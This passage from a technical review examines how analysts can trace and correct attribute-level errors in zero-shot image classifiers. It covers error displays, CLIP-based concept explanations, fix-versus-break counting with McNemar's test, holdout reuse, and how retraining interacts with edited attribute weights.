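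The bars leave out correct predictions, as did the display that pointed to the word "old" in the Lovecraft example. High "brown" values may be why the network recognizes most deer.

The most misleading case is an attribute with no bar. Rossi and colleagues give the example of a zebra, which people can describe as a horse with stripes. If no seen animal has stripes, the network cannot learn what stripes look like. But every seen animal then has the same table entry for "stripes", so the difference between any two is zero, and so is the attribute's term in every error. The tool would therefore show no bar for the attribute most likely to fail on zebras. Before relying on a short bar, the analyst should check that the seen animals differ in that attribute.

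### Do attribute errors carry over?

Reading the display this way assumes that the network will make similar attribute errors on an unseen animal and on seen animals with similar descriptions. Sahoo and Berger's case study reports the accuracy on sheep after the change, but it doesn't compare the attribute errors the analyst expected with those the network made on photographs of sheep.

Jayaraman and Grauman came closer to a direct test. They trained a separate detector for each attribute on 40 seen animals, then used the detectors' error rates to help build classifiers for ten unseen animals. If the "gray" detector recognizes only 60% of gray things, they assume it will miss 40% of elephants. Their method can then rely more on attributes that the detectors recognize well.

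They first estimated these error rates from photographs of seen animals, and then, for comparison, from photographs of the unseen animals themselves:

| Collection | Accuracy with error rates from seen classes | Accuracy with error rates from unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 43.0% | 54.2% |
| Objects | 26.0% | 33.5% |
| Scenes | 56.2% | 66.7% |

If the error rates had carried over fully, the two columns would be about equal. The gap probably overstates the loss somewhat, because the better figures use error rates measured on the test photographs. The rates from seen animals were still useful, since a version of the method that ignored detector errors reached only 36.7% on the animals.

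Jayaraman and Grauman also tried estimating the error rates from only the seen classes with descriptions most like those of the unseen ones, much as Sahoo and Berger's analyst does by picking moose, ox and deer. They report a "negligible" effect but give no figures, and their detectors used older image features than Sahoo and Berger's network. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust error rates from three similar animals more than those from all 40.

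Zhang, Sun and Lyu write in *SAGE* (AAAI 2026) that the source of a wrong class prediction "seldom aligns with attribute-level errors". If true, this would be a serious objection to Sahoo and Berger's method, but Zhang, Sun and Lyu use the claim to motivate their own system and don't report how often such mismatches occur. The ox example shows that they are at least possible, since a perfectly predicted attribute can have a positive term and a badly predicted one can have a negative term.

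Their system still tries to locate the source of each error, but more coarsely. It divides the attributes into three groups: global ones such as "fast" and "big", context ones such as "swims", and local ones such as "paws". A separate branch of the network handles each group. When the system misclassifies a training photograph, it checks which branches favour a wrong class over the true one and pulls those branches towards stored examples of the true class.

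The system recognized 83.7% of the unseen animals with this correction and 75.8% without it. Accuracy on unseen birds and scenes also fell when Zhang and colleagues removed the correction. The experiment shows that the correction helps with classes that have no training photographs, but not that the system had identified the group responsible for the errors. To show that, they would have needed to compare the results with those from applying the same correction to all three branches or to one picked at random.

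The choice of seen classes also matters. Rossi and colleagues tested three models that generate artificial image features for unseen classes from their attributes and then train an ordinary classifier on those features. On the animal photographs, changing which animals were seen made accuracy vary roughly two to ten times as much as changing the random starting point of training, though part of that variation must come from having different animals in the test.

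Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the same five unseen animals throughout. Each larger set of seen animals contains the smaller ones:

| Seen animals in training | CLSWGAN | TF-VAEGAN | FREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 76.9% | 85.5% | 84.8% |
| 35 | 72.2% | 69.3% | 67.8% |
| 40 | 88.9% | 81.1% | 78.5% |
| 45 | 97.6% | 96.6% | 96.8% |

Adding the first five animals to the training set made all three models worse at recognizing the same unseen animals, and two of the models lost more than 16 points. Adding more animals then brought all three above 96%. The exact figures are noisy because the test has only five animals, so a change in one can move the average by up to 20 points. The results still suggest that how well a model recognizes an unseen animal depends heavily on which other animals it trained on. An analyst who has judged the risk for sheep would have to judge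 it again after adding an animal to the training set.

Similar descriptions don't guarantee good results either. When Rossi and colleagues trained CLSWGAN on the animals with the most typical descriptions and tested it on the outliers, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 50.8%, as one would expect if knowledge carries over best between similar animals. But accuracy was even lower, at 42.2%, when they trained it on the outliers and tested it on the typical animals, possibly because the typical animals resemble one another and are hard to tell apart. These experiments test the assumption only indirectly, because the models work differently from Sahoo and Berger's and the experiments measured class accuracy rather than attribute errors.

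An analyst could also choose the seen classes less arbitrarily than by looking at a map. In *Explainable Zero-shot Learning via Attentive Graph Convolutional Network and Knowledge Graphs*, Geng, Chen and colleagues train a model that learns how much each seen class contributes to recognizing an unseen one. For the serval, a wild cat with a cat-like face and a cheetah-like body, the important classes might be cat and cheetah. The program then searches databases for what the animals have in common, such as sharp ears, and writes an explanation. The important classes would be a sensible starting point for Sahoo and Berger's analyst, but the method doesn't predict which attributes the model will get wrong.

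### Applying the method to vision-language models

Many zero-shot image classifiers now use vision-language models such as CLIP instead of a class-attribute table. These models turn images and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared directly. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, according to *CLIPure* (2025). To classify a photograph, the program compares it with a sentence for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a sheep", and picks the closest match.

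This removes two things that Sahoo and Berger's method depends on. The first is a clear line between seen and unseen classes. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, which almost certainly included pictures of sheep and horses, so an analyst can't easily choose a set of seen animals to predict errors on unseen ones.

The second is a set of named attributes. CLIP's score is also a sum of products, so the wrong class's lead can be split into one term per number, but the numbers have no names. Writing attributes into the text helps only partly. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) has a language model write several descriptions of each class, then averages their vectors into one. A class's score is therefore proportional to the sum of the image's similarities to its descriptions. An analyst could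 see which description of a sheep fitted the image badly, but couldn't compare the sheep and the horse on a shared attribute such as "brown", because the two classes have different descriptions.

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, restore the shared attributes. Their method, EZPC, starts from a long list of phrases such as "has feathers", which a language model wrote for the class names. For ImageNet, the list has 4,751 phrases. EZPC then learns a table A that converts CLIP's numbers for an image or a class name into one value per phrase. If c_x holds the values for the image and c_y those for class y, the score is

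$$c_x \cdot c_y = \sum_j c_{x,j}\, c_{y,j}$$

This is the same kind of sum as in Sahoo and Berger's classifier, so an analyst could split an error in the same way, with one term c_{x,j}(c_{wrong,j} − c_{true,j}) for each phrase j. Ozdemir and colleagues use the sum to explain predictions and don't test whether it can anticipate errors. The problem with the labels would also arise here, because a phrase could have a positive term even when its value for the image was right.

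The explanations are exact for EZPC's own predictions, but these can differ from CLIP's, so an error that EZPC explains may be one that CLIP didn't make. When Ozdemir and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into seen and unseen ones to train the table A, EZPC's accuracy on the unseen classes was 49.4%, compared with 54.8% for CLIP alone. On a smaller set of 100 classes, the difference was under two points.

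EZPC's phrases can also be misleading. The explanation for the cardinal, a red bird, included "a red crest on the head" but also "a pack of dholes" (dholes are wild dogs). For a picture of the sea, EZPC listed a hammock that wasn't there. Training can be set to favour CLIP's original predictions more strongly over the meaning of the phrases, which improved accuracy slightly but brought more unrelated phrases into the explanations. With thousands of overlapping phrases, one visual property can also be divided among many terms. "A red head" and "a red crest on the head" each get a share of the cardinal's redness, so an analyst who looked only at the largest term could underestimate how much colour mattered.

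Hubness also occurs in vision-language models. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied a common adjustment to CLIP. Its vectors for images and for texts form two separate clusters, and researchers have tried to improve the model by moving the clusters closer together. The simplest method calculates the difference g between the average image vector and the average text vector, then shifts the images one way and the texts the other. For a given image, the only part of the change that differs between classes is

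$$-\alpha\, (g \cdot t_c)$$

where t_c is the text vector of class c and α is the strength of the shift. Before the program rescales the vectors to equal length, this is a fixed bonus or penalty for each class, whatever the image shows. It has the same form as the constant advantage f̄·z_y in an attribute classifier.

Across ten image collections, classes with a larger bonus tended to receive more predictions after a strong shift. In the worst settings, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong, and five classes in each collection received 67% of them on average. When Sato and colleagues subtracted the estimated bonus from the scores, predictions became less concentrated in every collection, and accuracy partly recovered in most. For a second method, which retrains CLIP, they found only a weaker association between concentrated predictions and lower accuracy.

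An analyst can look for such hubs without labelled images by counting how often the classifier predicts each class, then comparing those counts with how common the classes are. In one collection with very uneven class sizes, retraining CLIP made the predictions slightly more concentrated and also more accurate. If a class receives far more predictions than its actual frequency can explain, the analyst should investigate its overall advantage before tracing its errors to particular attributes.

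## Why an edit fixes some predictions and breaks others, and how to count both

When an analyst decides that an attribute is causing errors, the obvious edit is to lower its weight. This also changes the scores of inputs that the classifier gets right, because the attribute contributes to those scores too.

### How far each margin moves

Suppose that each feature k has a weight a_k that starts at 1, as in Sahoo and Berger's tool, and that no retraining follows the edit. For an input with true class t and strongest rival r, the margin is

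$$m(x) = \sum_k a_k\, c_k(x) + b_t - b_r, \qquad c_k(x) = f_k(x)\,(W_{t,k} - W_{r,k})$$

The term c_k(x) is feature k's contribution to the margin, with the sign reversed from the ox example so that a positive value now favors the true class. Changing a_k by δ changes the margin by δ·c_k(x), and the prediction flips if the margin crosses zero. Lowering a weight therefore raises the margin on inputs where the feature was misleading and reduces it on inputs where the feature was useful.

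Take the invented horse and sheep classifier again, without the ox. The horse row has 2.0 for "brown" and 0 for "woolly", and the sheep row has 0.5 and 2.0. An analyst lowers the weight of "brown" from 1 to 0.8, so δ is −0.2:

| Photograph | Brown | Woolly | Margin before | Contribution of "brown" | Margin after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| muddy sheep | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.15 | −1.35 | +0.12 | fixed |
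| brown-fleeced sheep | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.20 | +0.04 | fixed |
| shorn brown sheep | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.80 | −1.20 | −0.56 | still wrong |
| white sheep | 0.1 | 0.9 | +1.65 | −0.15 | +1.68 | still right |
| bay horse | 0.9 | 0.1 | +1.15 | +1.35 | +0.88 | still right |
| shaggy brown pony | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.20 | +1.20 | −0.04 | broken |
| grey horse in winter coat | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.30 | +0.30 | −0.36 | still wrong |
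| cream horse | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.05 | +0.45 | −0.04 | broken |

The edit fixes the predictions for two sheep and breaks those for two horses. Accuracy stays at four out of eight, but the classifier now gets three sheep right instead of one, and one horse right instead of three. The brown-fleeced sheep and the shaggy pony have the same feature values, so the classifier can't get both right, whatever its weights.

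The cream horse flipped, even though it is barely brown, because its margin was only 0.05. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also reports that most newly broken predictions lie near the boundaries between classes. The number of predictions an edit breaks therefore depends on how many correct predictions had small margins before the edit, which a display of the errors alone doesn't show. With more than two classes, an edit may also change which class is the strongest rival, so the program has to recompute every score.

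The edit doesn't affect an input whose value for the feature is zero. A similar condition holds for edits to the final layer, such as those Ropinski and Kranz describe, which add a vector βd to one class's row of weights and subtract it from another's. This changes the two classes' scores in opposite directions by β times the dot product of d and the image's feature vector f(x). If the dot product is zero, the scores don't change.

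Edits to words can be very local because they don't affect inputs that lack those words. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) reports an edit to a model that controls a robot from written instructions. The model looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table, and the edit changed 65 rows of that table. Of the 765 test instructions, 430 used none of the edited rows, and the robot's success or failure stayed the same on all of them. Among the other 335, the edit fixed 48 failures and broke 4 successes. An attribute such as "brown" has some value in almost every photograph, so changing its weight can affect predictions on almost all of them.

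### Net change

Let F be the number of predictions that an edit fixes, B the number that it breaks, and N the number of test items. The net change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = \frac{F - B}{N}$$

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls fixes positive flips and breaks negative flips, and reports B/N separately as the negative flip rate. This is useful because people may already rely on predictions that used to be right. Some predictions change from one wrong class to another, which affects neither F nor B but moves errors between cells of the confusion matrix.

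A published "net score" may differ from the change in accuracy. For edits meant to correct existing errors, Ropinski and Kranz take the share of targeted errors that an edit corrects and subtract the share of originally correct images outside the target group that it breaks. Because the two shares have different denominators, an edit can score well and still lower accuracy. Suppose an edit corrects 15 of 20 targeted errors and breaks 36 of 900 correct predictions elsewhere. Its net score is 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71, but the classifier now makes 21 more mistakes. In their experiments, the edited networks' accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower than that of the unedited networks.

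### Whether the gain could be chance

Even an edit with no real benefit will rarely fix and break exactly equal numbers of test items. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, asks whether the difference is larger than chance would readily produce. It ignores the items on which the old and new classifiers are both right or both wrong. If the edit made no difference to accuracy in general, each remaining item would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

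$$\chi^2 = \frac{(F - B)^2}{F + B}$$

By the usual convention, a value above 3.84 counts as evidence of a real difference, because chance alone exceeds it about 5% of the time. Three edits tested on 1,000 items give these results:

| Fixed | Broken | Change in accuracy | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 | +0.8 points | 1.2 |
| 30 | 8 | +2.2 points | 12.7 |
| 8 | 0 | +0.8 points | 8.0 |

With 52 coin tosses, a gap of eight or more in either direction comes up about a third of the time, so the edit with 30 fixes and 22 breaks may well be useless. With 38 tosses, a gap of 22 or more comes up about once in 2,000 times. The evidence for the edit that fixed eight predictions and broke none is much better than for the one with 30 fixes and 22 breaks, but both have the same net gain, so someone who saw only the accuracy before and after couldn't tell them apart.

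The test has several versions. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, because counts are whole numbers. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios and found both this correction and the common "exact" version too cautious. They recommend the plain formula above or a variant called mid-p. The choice matters only near the threshold. In one of their medical examples, with 16 changes one way and 6 the other, the plain formula gives a probability of 0.033 and the exact version gives 0.053.

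Failing the test doesn't show that an edit is useless, since the test set may simply be too small. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items needed. If g is the real gain and r is the share of predictions that flip, the formula becomes

$$N^{*} = \frac{7.85\,(r - g^2)}{g^2}$$

The constant 7.85 corresponds to the 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If the real gain is 0.8 points and 5.2% of predictions flip, the analyst would need about 6,400 test items to detect it. With 1,000 items and the same share of flips, the analyst could reliably detect only gains of about 2 points or more. Kotawala found that 11 of 40 comparisons on one public leaderboard of language models also fell short of this standard.

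### Picking the best of many edits

McNemar's test is valid only if the analyst chose the edit before looking at the test results. In an interactive tool, people try an edit, look at the accuracy and try another. Suppose an analyst tries 20 independent, useless edits, each of which flips 52 of the 1,000 items. The net number of fixes from each edit averages zero, with a standard deviation of √52, or about 7.2 items. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best edit will appear to fix a net 1.87 × 7.2 ≈ 13.5 items on average. That is a gain of about 1.35 percentage points, which will disappear on new data. There is also a 31% chance that at least one of the 20 edits passes McNemar's test as an improvement.

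The effect can be much larger when small lucky choices add up. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst choosing features for a linear classifier. The 10,000 features were noise and the labels were random, so no classifier could do better than 50% on fresh data. The simulated analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training data and the held-out data and was large enough in both. Because the held-out data had been used to choose the features, a classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63% on that data but did no better than guessing on fresh data.

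Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program between the analyst and the held-out data. If the training and held-out results roughly agree, the program only confirms that they do. Otherwise, it gives the held-out result with random noise added. In the simulation, this prevented the false gain because the analyst learned too little about individual held-out examples to fit them. An interactive tool could in principle filter its accuracy display in the same way.

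Evidence from ordinary machine learning is more reassuring. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared using separate validation data to choose the best of 30 training settings with using the test data itself. Choosing on the test data inflated the scores, but in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task, the average inflation was smaller than the variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed. On one image task, the two methods picked the same settings in almost half the runs. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also notes that improvements on well-known, heavily reused test sets have largely carried over to newly collected ones.

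These results probably apply best when some options really are much better than others, since the same option then wins on any reasonable data set. If 20 edits are all useless, the one that scores best does so by chance. Real edits overlap (lowering "brown" by 0.1 and by 0.2 flips many of the same photographs), which makes the false gain smaller than 20 independent attempts would give. But *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that the usual protection against overfitting can weaken when people track several criteria at once. An analyst who watches 50 per-class accuracies has many more chances to find something that improved.

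In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested language models and found that the best prompt's score on the data used to pick it was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference score. Part of that gap arises because the two scores measure different things. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) reports a similar problem with weight edits to a small language model, where edits that won by a small margin on the development data didn't always hold up on hidden data.

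The simplest remedy is to choose the edit on one set of labelled examples and test only the final choice on another. The test is then less precise because it uses fewer examples. If the analyst splits 1,000 items in half, the smallest reliably detectable gain rises from about 2 points to 2.8. If the result is disappointing and the analyst adjusts the weights again, that test set has become part of the data used to choose the edit, and the next edit needs a new test set.

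### Telling an improvement from a shift

Overall accuracy on a clean final test can rise even when one class gets worse, so the analyst should count fixed and broken predictions for each class. Testing 50 classes at a 5% significance threshold would produce two or three false alarms by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% here. A class with ten test photographs can't meet that threshold even if all ten flip from right to wrong, because if fixes and breaks were equally likely, ten changes would all go the same way about 0.2% of the time. For rare classes, several broken predictions are a reason to collect more photographs before deciding, even if they don't meet the threshold.

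An edit can also harm part of a class. It may improve accuracy on sheep overall but reduce it on brown sheep, and comparing the worst subgroup's accuracy before and after the edit can reveal this. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a "Whac-a-Mole" effect, documented in 2023, in which reducing a network's reliance on one misleading feature increases its reliance on another. In the table of eight photographs, lowering "brown" left "woolly" with more influence, which is why the shaggy pony was misclassified as a sheep. A program can check only the subgroups that someone has labeled, so it will miss damage to any that nobody thought of.

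If the tool retrains the classifier after an edit, some predictions will change for reasons unrelated to the edit. Dietterich points out that McNemar's test doesn't directly measure variation from the choice of training examples or from randomness in training, such as the starting weights. A researcher can measure the effect of that randomness by retraining several times with the old attribute weights and several times with the new ones. If two runs with the same attribute weights differ on 50 of 1,000 items, an edit that flips 52 may have had no effect. When training is fast enough to run ten times, Dietterich recommends splitting the data in half five times, training on each half and testing on the other.

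When a network is edited without retraining, the variation in results may come from the editing itself. Ropinski and Kranz found almost no difference between the average net scores of networks trained from different random starts, but a standard deviation of 0.17 between editing attempts on the same network. In that case, it makes more sense to repeat the editing than to train more networks.

An analyst can also compare an edit with a random edit of the same size. Random edits fix some errors too, because some wrong predictions have margins just below zero. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) measured this on questions that a language model had got wrong. Moving the model's internal values halfway towards those for an unaltered version of the question corrected 51.4% of the failures, while random changes of equal size corrected 2.8%. The test included only failures, so it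 could not measure breaks. An analyst who tests an edit only on misclassified photographs will also miss any breaks, and even a random edit may look useful.

Zhang, Wang and Lin ran the comparison on all 765 instructions. The chosen edit fixed 48 failures and broke 4 successes, while moving the same 65 rows by the same distances in random directions fixed 7 and broke 15. They tried only one set of random directions, but the difference is large enough to rule out that any disturbance of those rows would have helped. Someone using an attribute tool could lower 20 random attributes one at a time and see whether the attribute they originally picked stands out.

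An edit can do damage that accuracy doesn't measure. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) found this damage in language models that had kept their accuracy. If people use a classifier's scores to decide which predictions to check by hand, the analyst should also test whether low-scoring predictions are still more likely to be wrong after the edit.

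### When moving the errors is worthwhile

Moving errors can be the right thing to do if some do more harm than others. Suppose a hospital's classifier predicts which emergency patients will need a bed, and an edit fixes 10 missed admissions but creates 30 false alarms among 1,000 patients. Accuracy falls by 2 points, but the edit is worth making if a missed admission does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm. McNemar's test doesn't fit this case, because it counts every flip equally. The analyst can instead assign a harm value to each kind of error and compare the harm per patient before and after the edit, using a paired t-test or resampling, which Kotawala gives for graded scores. The analyst has to set these values before anyone sees the results, since almost any edit looks good under some choice of values.

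A shift may also help if some classes are more common in use than in the test set. In the table of eight photographs, the edit did not change accuracy because there were equal numbers of sheep and horses. On a sheep farm with one horse, the same edit would probably clearly improve accuracy.

A simpler way to favour sheep is to raise the constant b in the sheep row. Adding 0.21 to it fixes the same two sheep and breaks the same two horses as lowering the weight of "brown". For those photographs, tracing the errors to an attribute achieved no more than a general preference for sheep would have. To show that "brown" was the right thing to change, the analyst would need an edit that fixes more sheep than raising b does while breaking the same number of horses.

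## Changing attribute weights and attribute tables in zero-shot classifiers

Lowering the weight of "brown" in the table of eight photographs didn't change the photographs' feature values, so simple arithmetic was enough to predict every flip. Sahoo and Berger's tool retrains the network after each edit, so the feature values can change too. The new values may strengthen, weaken or cancel the edit's effect.

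### What happens to a lowered weight in training

Sahoo and Berger put the attribute weights in a diagonal matrix D, a square table with the weights down the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The score of class y then becomes

$$s_D(x, y) = f(x) \cdot D z_y = \sum_k a_k\, f_k(x)\, z_{y,k}$$

where a_k is the weight of attribute k. Four clicks on "brown" take its weight from 1 to 0.6. Because this scales the whole "brown" column of the class-attribute table, the edit applies to all 50 animals, even if the analyst is worried only about sheep.

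In principle, retraining can undo this completely. That is an inference from the formula, not one of Sahoo and Berger's findings. Their f is a network with two layers. Suppose the second layer is linear, with one row of network weights per attribute. If training divides each row by the corresponding attribute weight, the network outputs D⁻¹f(x) instead of f(x), and

$$D^{-1} f(x) \cdot D z_y = f(x) \cdot z_y$$

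Every score returns to its value before the edit, for both seen and unseen animals. The argument fails if the weight is exactly zero, since multiplying zero by any number can't restore the old contribution, or if something limits the outputs, such as a last step that squeezes them between 0 and 1.

The network can still compute the old scores with a weight of 0.5, so any lasting effect of the weight must come from how training reaches a solution.

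Many training programs use regularization, which penalizes large network weights. To cancel an attribute weight of a, the network needs a row 1/a times as large. If the penalty is on squared weights, the penalty for that row is 1/a² times as large, which is about twice as large when a is 0.7 and four times as large when a is 0.5.

The weight a also affects the speed of learning. Under plain gradient descent, the training signal for the "brown" row is a times as strong as before, because the row is multiplied by a in the scores. The resulting change to the row is then multiplied by a again in the score, so the attribute's contribution grows a² times as fast, or a quarter as fast at a weight of 0.5. Some training algorithms, such as Adam, rescale the steps for each parameter, which removes one of the two factors. At the same weight, the contribution would then grow about half as fast.

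How quickly an attribute's weight grows matters because Sahoo and Berger use a max-margin loss, in which a photograph stops affecting training once its true class leads by the required margin. The weights that grow quickly supply most of that margin, and the slower ones stop growing before they catch up.

An invented example with two seen animals shows how much can depend on this. The deer has 1 in the table for both "brown" and "hooves", and the seal has 0 for both. Training on a photograph of a deer has to give the deer a lead of 1 over the seal. If training starts from zero with equal attribute weights, the two attributes end up contributing 0.5 each. The analyst then lowers the weight of "brown" to 0.5:

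| After the edit | Contribution of "brown" | Contribution of "hooves" | Deer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Training continues from the old network | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Training starts again from zero | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Retraining cancels the edit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The three retrained networks do equally well on the deer, so their training accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but they can still disagree about an unseen animal. Suppose a brown sheep gets the same "brown" value as the deer, the table gives horses 1 for "brown" and sheep 0, and the other attributes together favour the sheep by 0.27. The classifier then gets the sheep right only if "brown" contributes less than 0.27. The edit works without retraining or if training starts from zero, but fails if training continues from the old network.

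Training has even more freedom in the real classifier, which has 40 seen animals and 85 attributes. Training uses a photograph's attribute values only to compute 40 scores, one for each seen animal. The values can therefore change in at least 45 independent ways without changing any of those scores, and most such changes will affect the scores of unseen animals. Photographs of seen animals can't determine which values are right, so the result depends on things like the starting point, the regularization and the attribute weights. Even if an attribute's weight is set to zero, the network may be able to reproduce every seen animal's score from the other 84 attributes.

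Lowering the weight therefore makes the network rely less on "brown" only where it can classify the training photographs using other attributes instead. To check the effect, the analyst can compare the weighted attribute value, a_k f_k(x), on seen animals before and after retraining. If the value for "brown" is still as large relative to the other attributes, training has cancelled the edit. For a second comparison, the analyst can apply the new weights to the old network. The effect of this is easy to predict, but training has not adjusted the margins to the new weights.

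Sahoo and Berger give 0.5 to 0.7 as the useful range for a lowered weight. Under plain gradient descent, a classifier would learn an attribute with a weight in that range between a quarter and half as fast as the others. At 0.2, it would learn the attribute at 4% of the normal speed, and the attribute would contribute almost nothing. Much lower weights therefore plausibly did more harm than good.

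### The gain on sheep and the loss elsewhere

In the case study, lowering "brown" and "tail" raised accuracy on sheep from 47.6% to 81.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.1%.

If the overall figure is the mean over ten unseen animals, accuracy on some animals must have fallen. A 1.9-point rise in the mean is a total rise of 19 points, and sheep alone gained 33.5, so the other nine animals lost 14.5 points between them. That loss could be spread across all nine or concentrated in one. Horses are the most likely to have lost accuracy, since the analyst lowered "brown" to stop the classifier from mistaking sheep for horses, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

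If the overall figure is instead the share of all test photographs classified correctly, accuracy on the other animals still fell on balance, provided that sheep made up more than 5.7% of the photographs. They would make up 10% if the ten classes were the same size. Either way, the result matches Sahoo and Berger's warning that helping one category may hurt others.

Sahoo and Berger leave the data split, the accuracy measure and any repeated runs to a supplement, although all of these matter when the gain is only 1.9 points. They can't have used the older standard split, because sheep and horses are both training animals there. The newer split by Xian and colleagues fits better, because it has horses among the unseen animals. When Xian and colleagues tested the max-margin method that Sahoo and Berger build on, it scored 61.9% on that split. If the figures are comparable, the steered classifier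 was still almost seven points below an unsteered version of the same method. Different image features or training settings could easily explain this gap, but it suggests that ordinary tuning might have improved accuracy more than the edit did.

The choice of accuracy measure can also change a result by more than 1.9 points. On an earlier version of the animal collection, Xian and colleagues found that one method's published accuracy of 84.7% dropped to 82.0% when they averaged over classes instead of photographs. Randomness in training seems to matter less. When they reran the max-margin method on the same collection, they got 67.2% instead of the original 66.7%, and they attribute such small differences to random sampling during training. The gain of 33.5 points on sheep is far larger than this 0.5-point difference, although the accuracy of one class can vary much more between runs than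 the average does.

The 81.1% accuracy on sheep also doesn't measure how many other animals the classifier now labels "sheep". A program that labeled every photograph "sheep" would score 100%. As with the muddy sheep, the important test is whether lowering "brown" works better than simply raising the sheep's score on every photograph.

An analyst with no photographs of sheep wouldn't know any of these figures, but could try the same kind of edit on other animals first. Xian and colleagues split the 40 training animals into 27 for training and 13 for choosing settings. A steering tool could use the same split, training on the 27, treating the 13 as unseen, and letting the analyst use the error display to choose edits for some of the 13. It would then count how many predictions the edits fixed and how many they broke across all 13.

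This would show whether edits chosen this way usually help the intended animal and how much they usually worsen results for the others, which a single successful case study can't show. It wouldn't show what happens to sheep, and a network trained on fewer animals may behave differently.

### Letting measured error rates choose the attributes

A program can lower the weight of an unreliable attribute without a person's help. Jayaraman and Grauman's program uses the attribute detectors' error rates on seen animals to select which attributes to rely on.

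The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the value for "gray" is above 0.4. The program has no photographs of the unseen animals, so it builds the trees from their rows in the class-attribute table. An elephant's row would go entirely down the "yes" branch for "gray" if the detector were perfect, but if the detector finds only 60% of gray things, the program sends 0.6 of the row down that branch and 0.4 down the other.

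A "gray" detector is useless if it answers "yes" equally often for gray animals and for all others. Splitting on its answer leaves the same mix of animals in each branch, so the information gain is zero and the program never picks that question for the tree. If a detector is poor but not useless, the program can look for a threshold at which it still helps. Suppose the "gray" detector misses many gray animals but rarely gives a false alarm. A "yes" is then strong evidence that an animal is gray, but a "no" is only weak evidence that it isn't. A single attribute weight can't express that difference, because it scales high and low values alike.

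Jayaraman and Grauman compared their program with DAP (direct attribute prediction), then a widely used method that takes the detectors' outputs at face value:

| Collection | DAP | With error rates from seen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 40.5% | 43.0% |
| Objects | 18.1% | 26.0% |
| Scenes | 52.5% | 56.2% |

The gain on animals was 2.5 points, not much more than the overall gain in Sahoo and Berger's case study, though the two experiments differ too much for a close comparison. With only 500 images to train the animal attribute detectors, both methods did worse, but the gap widened to 7.6 points (28.0% against 20.4%). In another experiment, the researchers started with perfect attribute values and added artificial errors. Their program had a larger advantage when some attributes were noisier than others, which makes sense because there is little to gain from choosing among equally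 unreliable attributes.

An automatic method like this would be a good baseline for a steering tool. It uses much the same evidence as the analyst, errors on seen animals, but considers all the attributes at once instead of the one or two with the longest bars. If a person can't beat it, there is little reason to have them set the weights, though the display may still help explain errors.

A few labelled photographs of the unseen animals would also help. Jayaraman and Grauman's program can combine such photographs with the attribute descriptions, and the descriptions still improved accuracy on the animals when it had 200 labelled images. Someone who can find a few sheep photographs may do better to train the classifier on them than to keep guessing the weight of "brown".

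### Changing a single entry in the table

An attribute weight affects a whole column of the class-attribute table, but often the error the analyst wants to fix is in one cell. If the sheep in the photographs are browner than the table suggests, the direct correction is to raise the sheep's entry for "brown".

Changing the sheep's entry for "brown" in the attribute table would not require retraining Sahoo and Berger's classifier, because sheep are unseen and training uses only the rows of seen animals. Raising the entry from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.2 × f_brown(x) to the sheep score of every photograph and changes no other scores. This can still cause errors, since photographs of brown horses also get a higher sheep score. But it can only change predictions from other animals to sheep, so an analyst can look for new errors among the photographs newly classified as sheep. Lowering the weight of "brown"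 can change a prediction from any animal to any other.

Someone with labelled test photographs could also abuse the table by adjusting the sheep row until sheep scored well. The row would then no longer describe sheep, and its numbers would be ordinary classifier weights with attribute names.

### Building a table by answering questions

Jia, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Visual Explainable Active Learning for Zero-Shot Classification* that Sahoo and Berger's tool assumes a class-attribute table already exists. Their own tool, Semantic Navigator, helps an analyst build one from scratch. Each cell in the table is 1 if the animal has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't.

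The underlying classifier, EXEM, labels photographs by their positions in a 500-dimensional space, whereas Sahoo and Berger's estimates attributes such as how brown a photograph is. A network already trained on ImageNet turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, which the program compresses to 500. The program averages the positions of each seen animal's photographs and learns to predict that average from the animal's row in the table, using a separate regression for each dimension. For an unseen animal, it predicts a position from the row the analyst has written. It then labels each photograph with the animal whose predicted position is closest.

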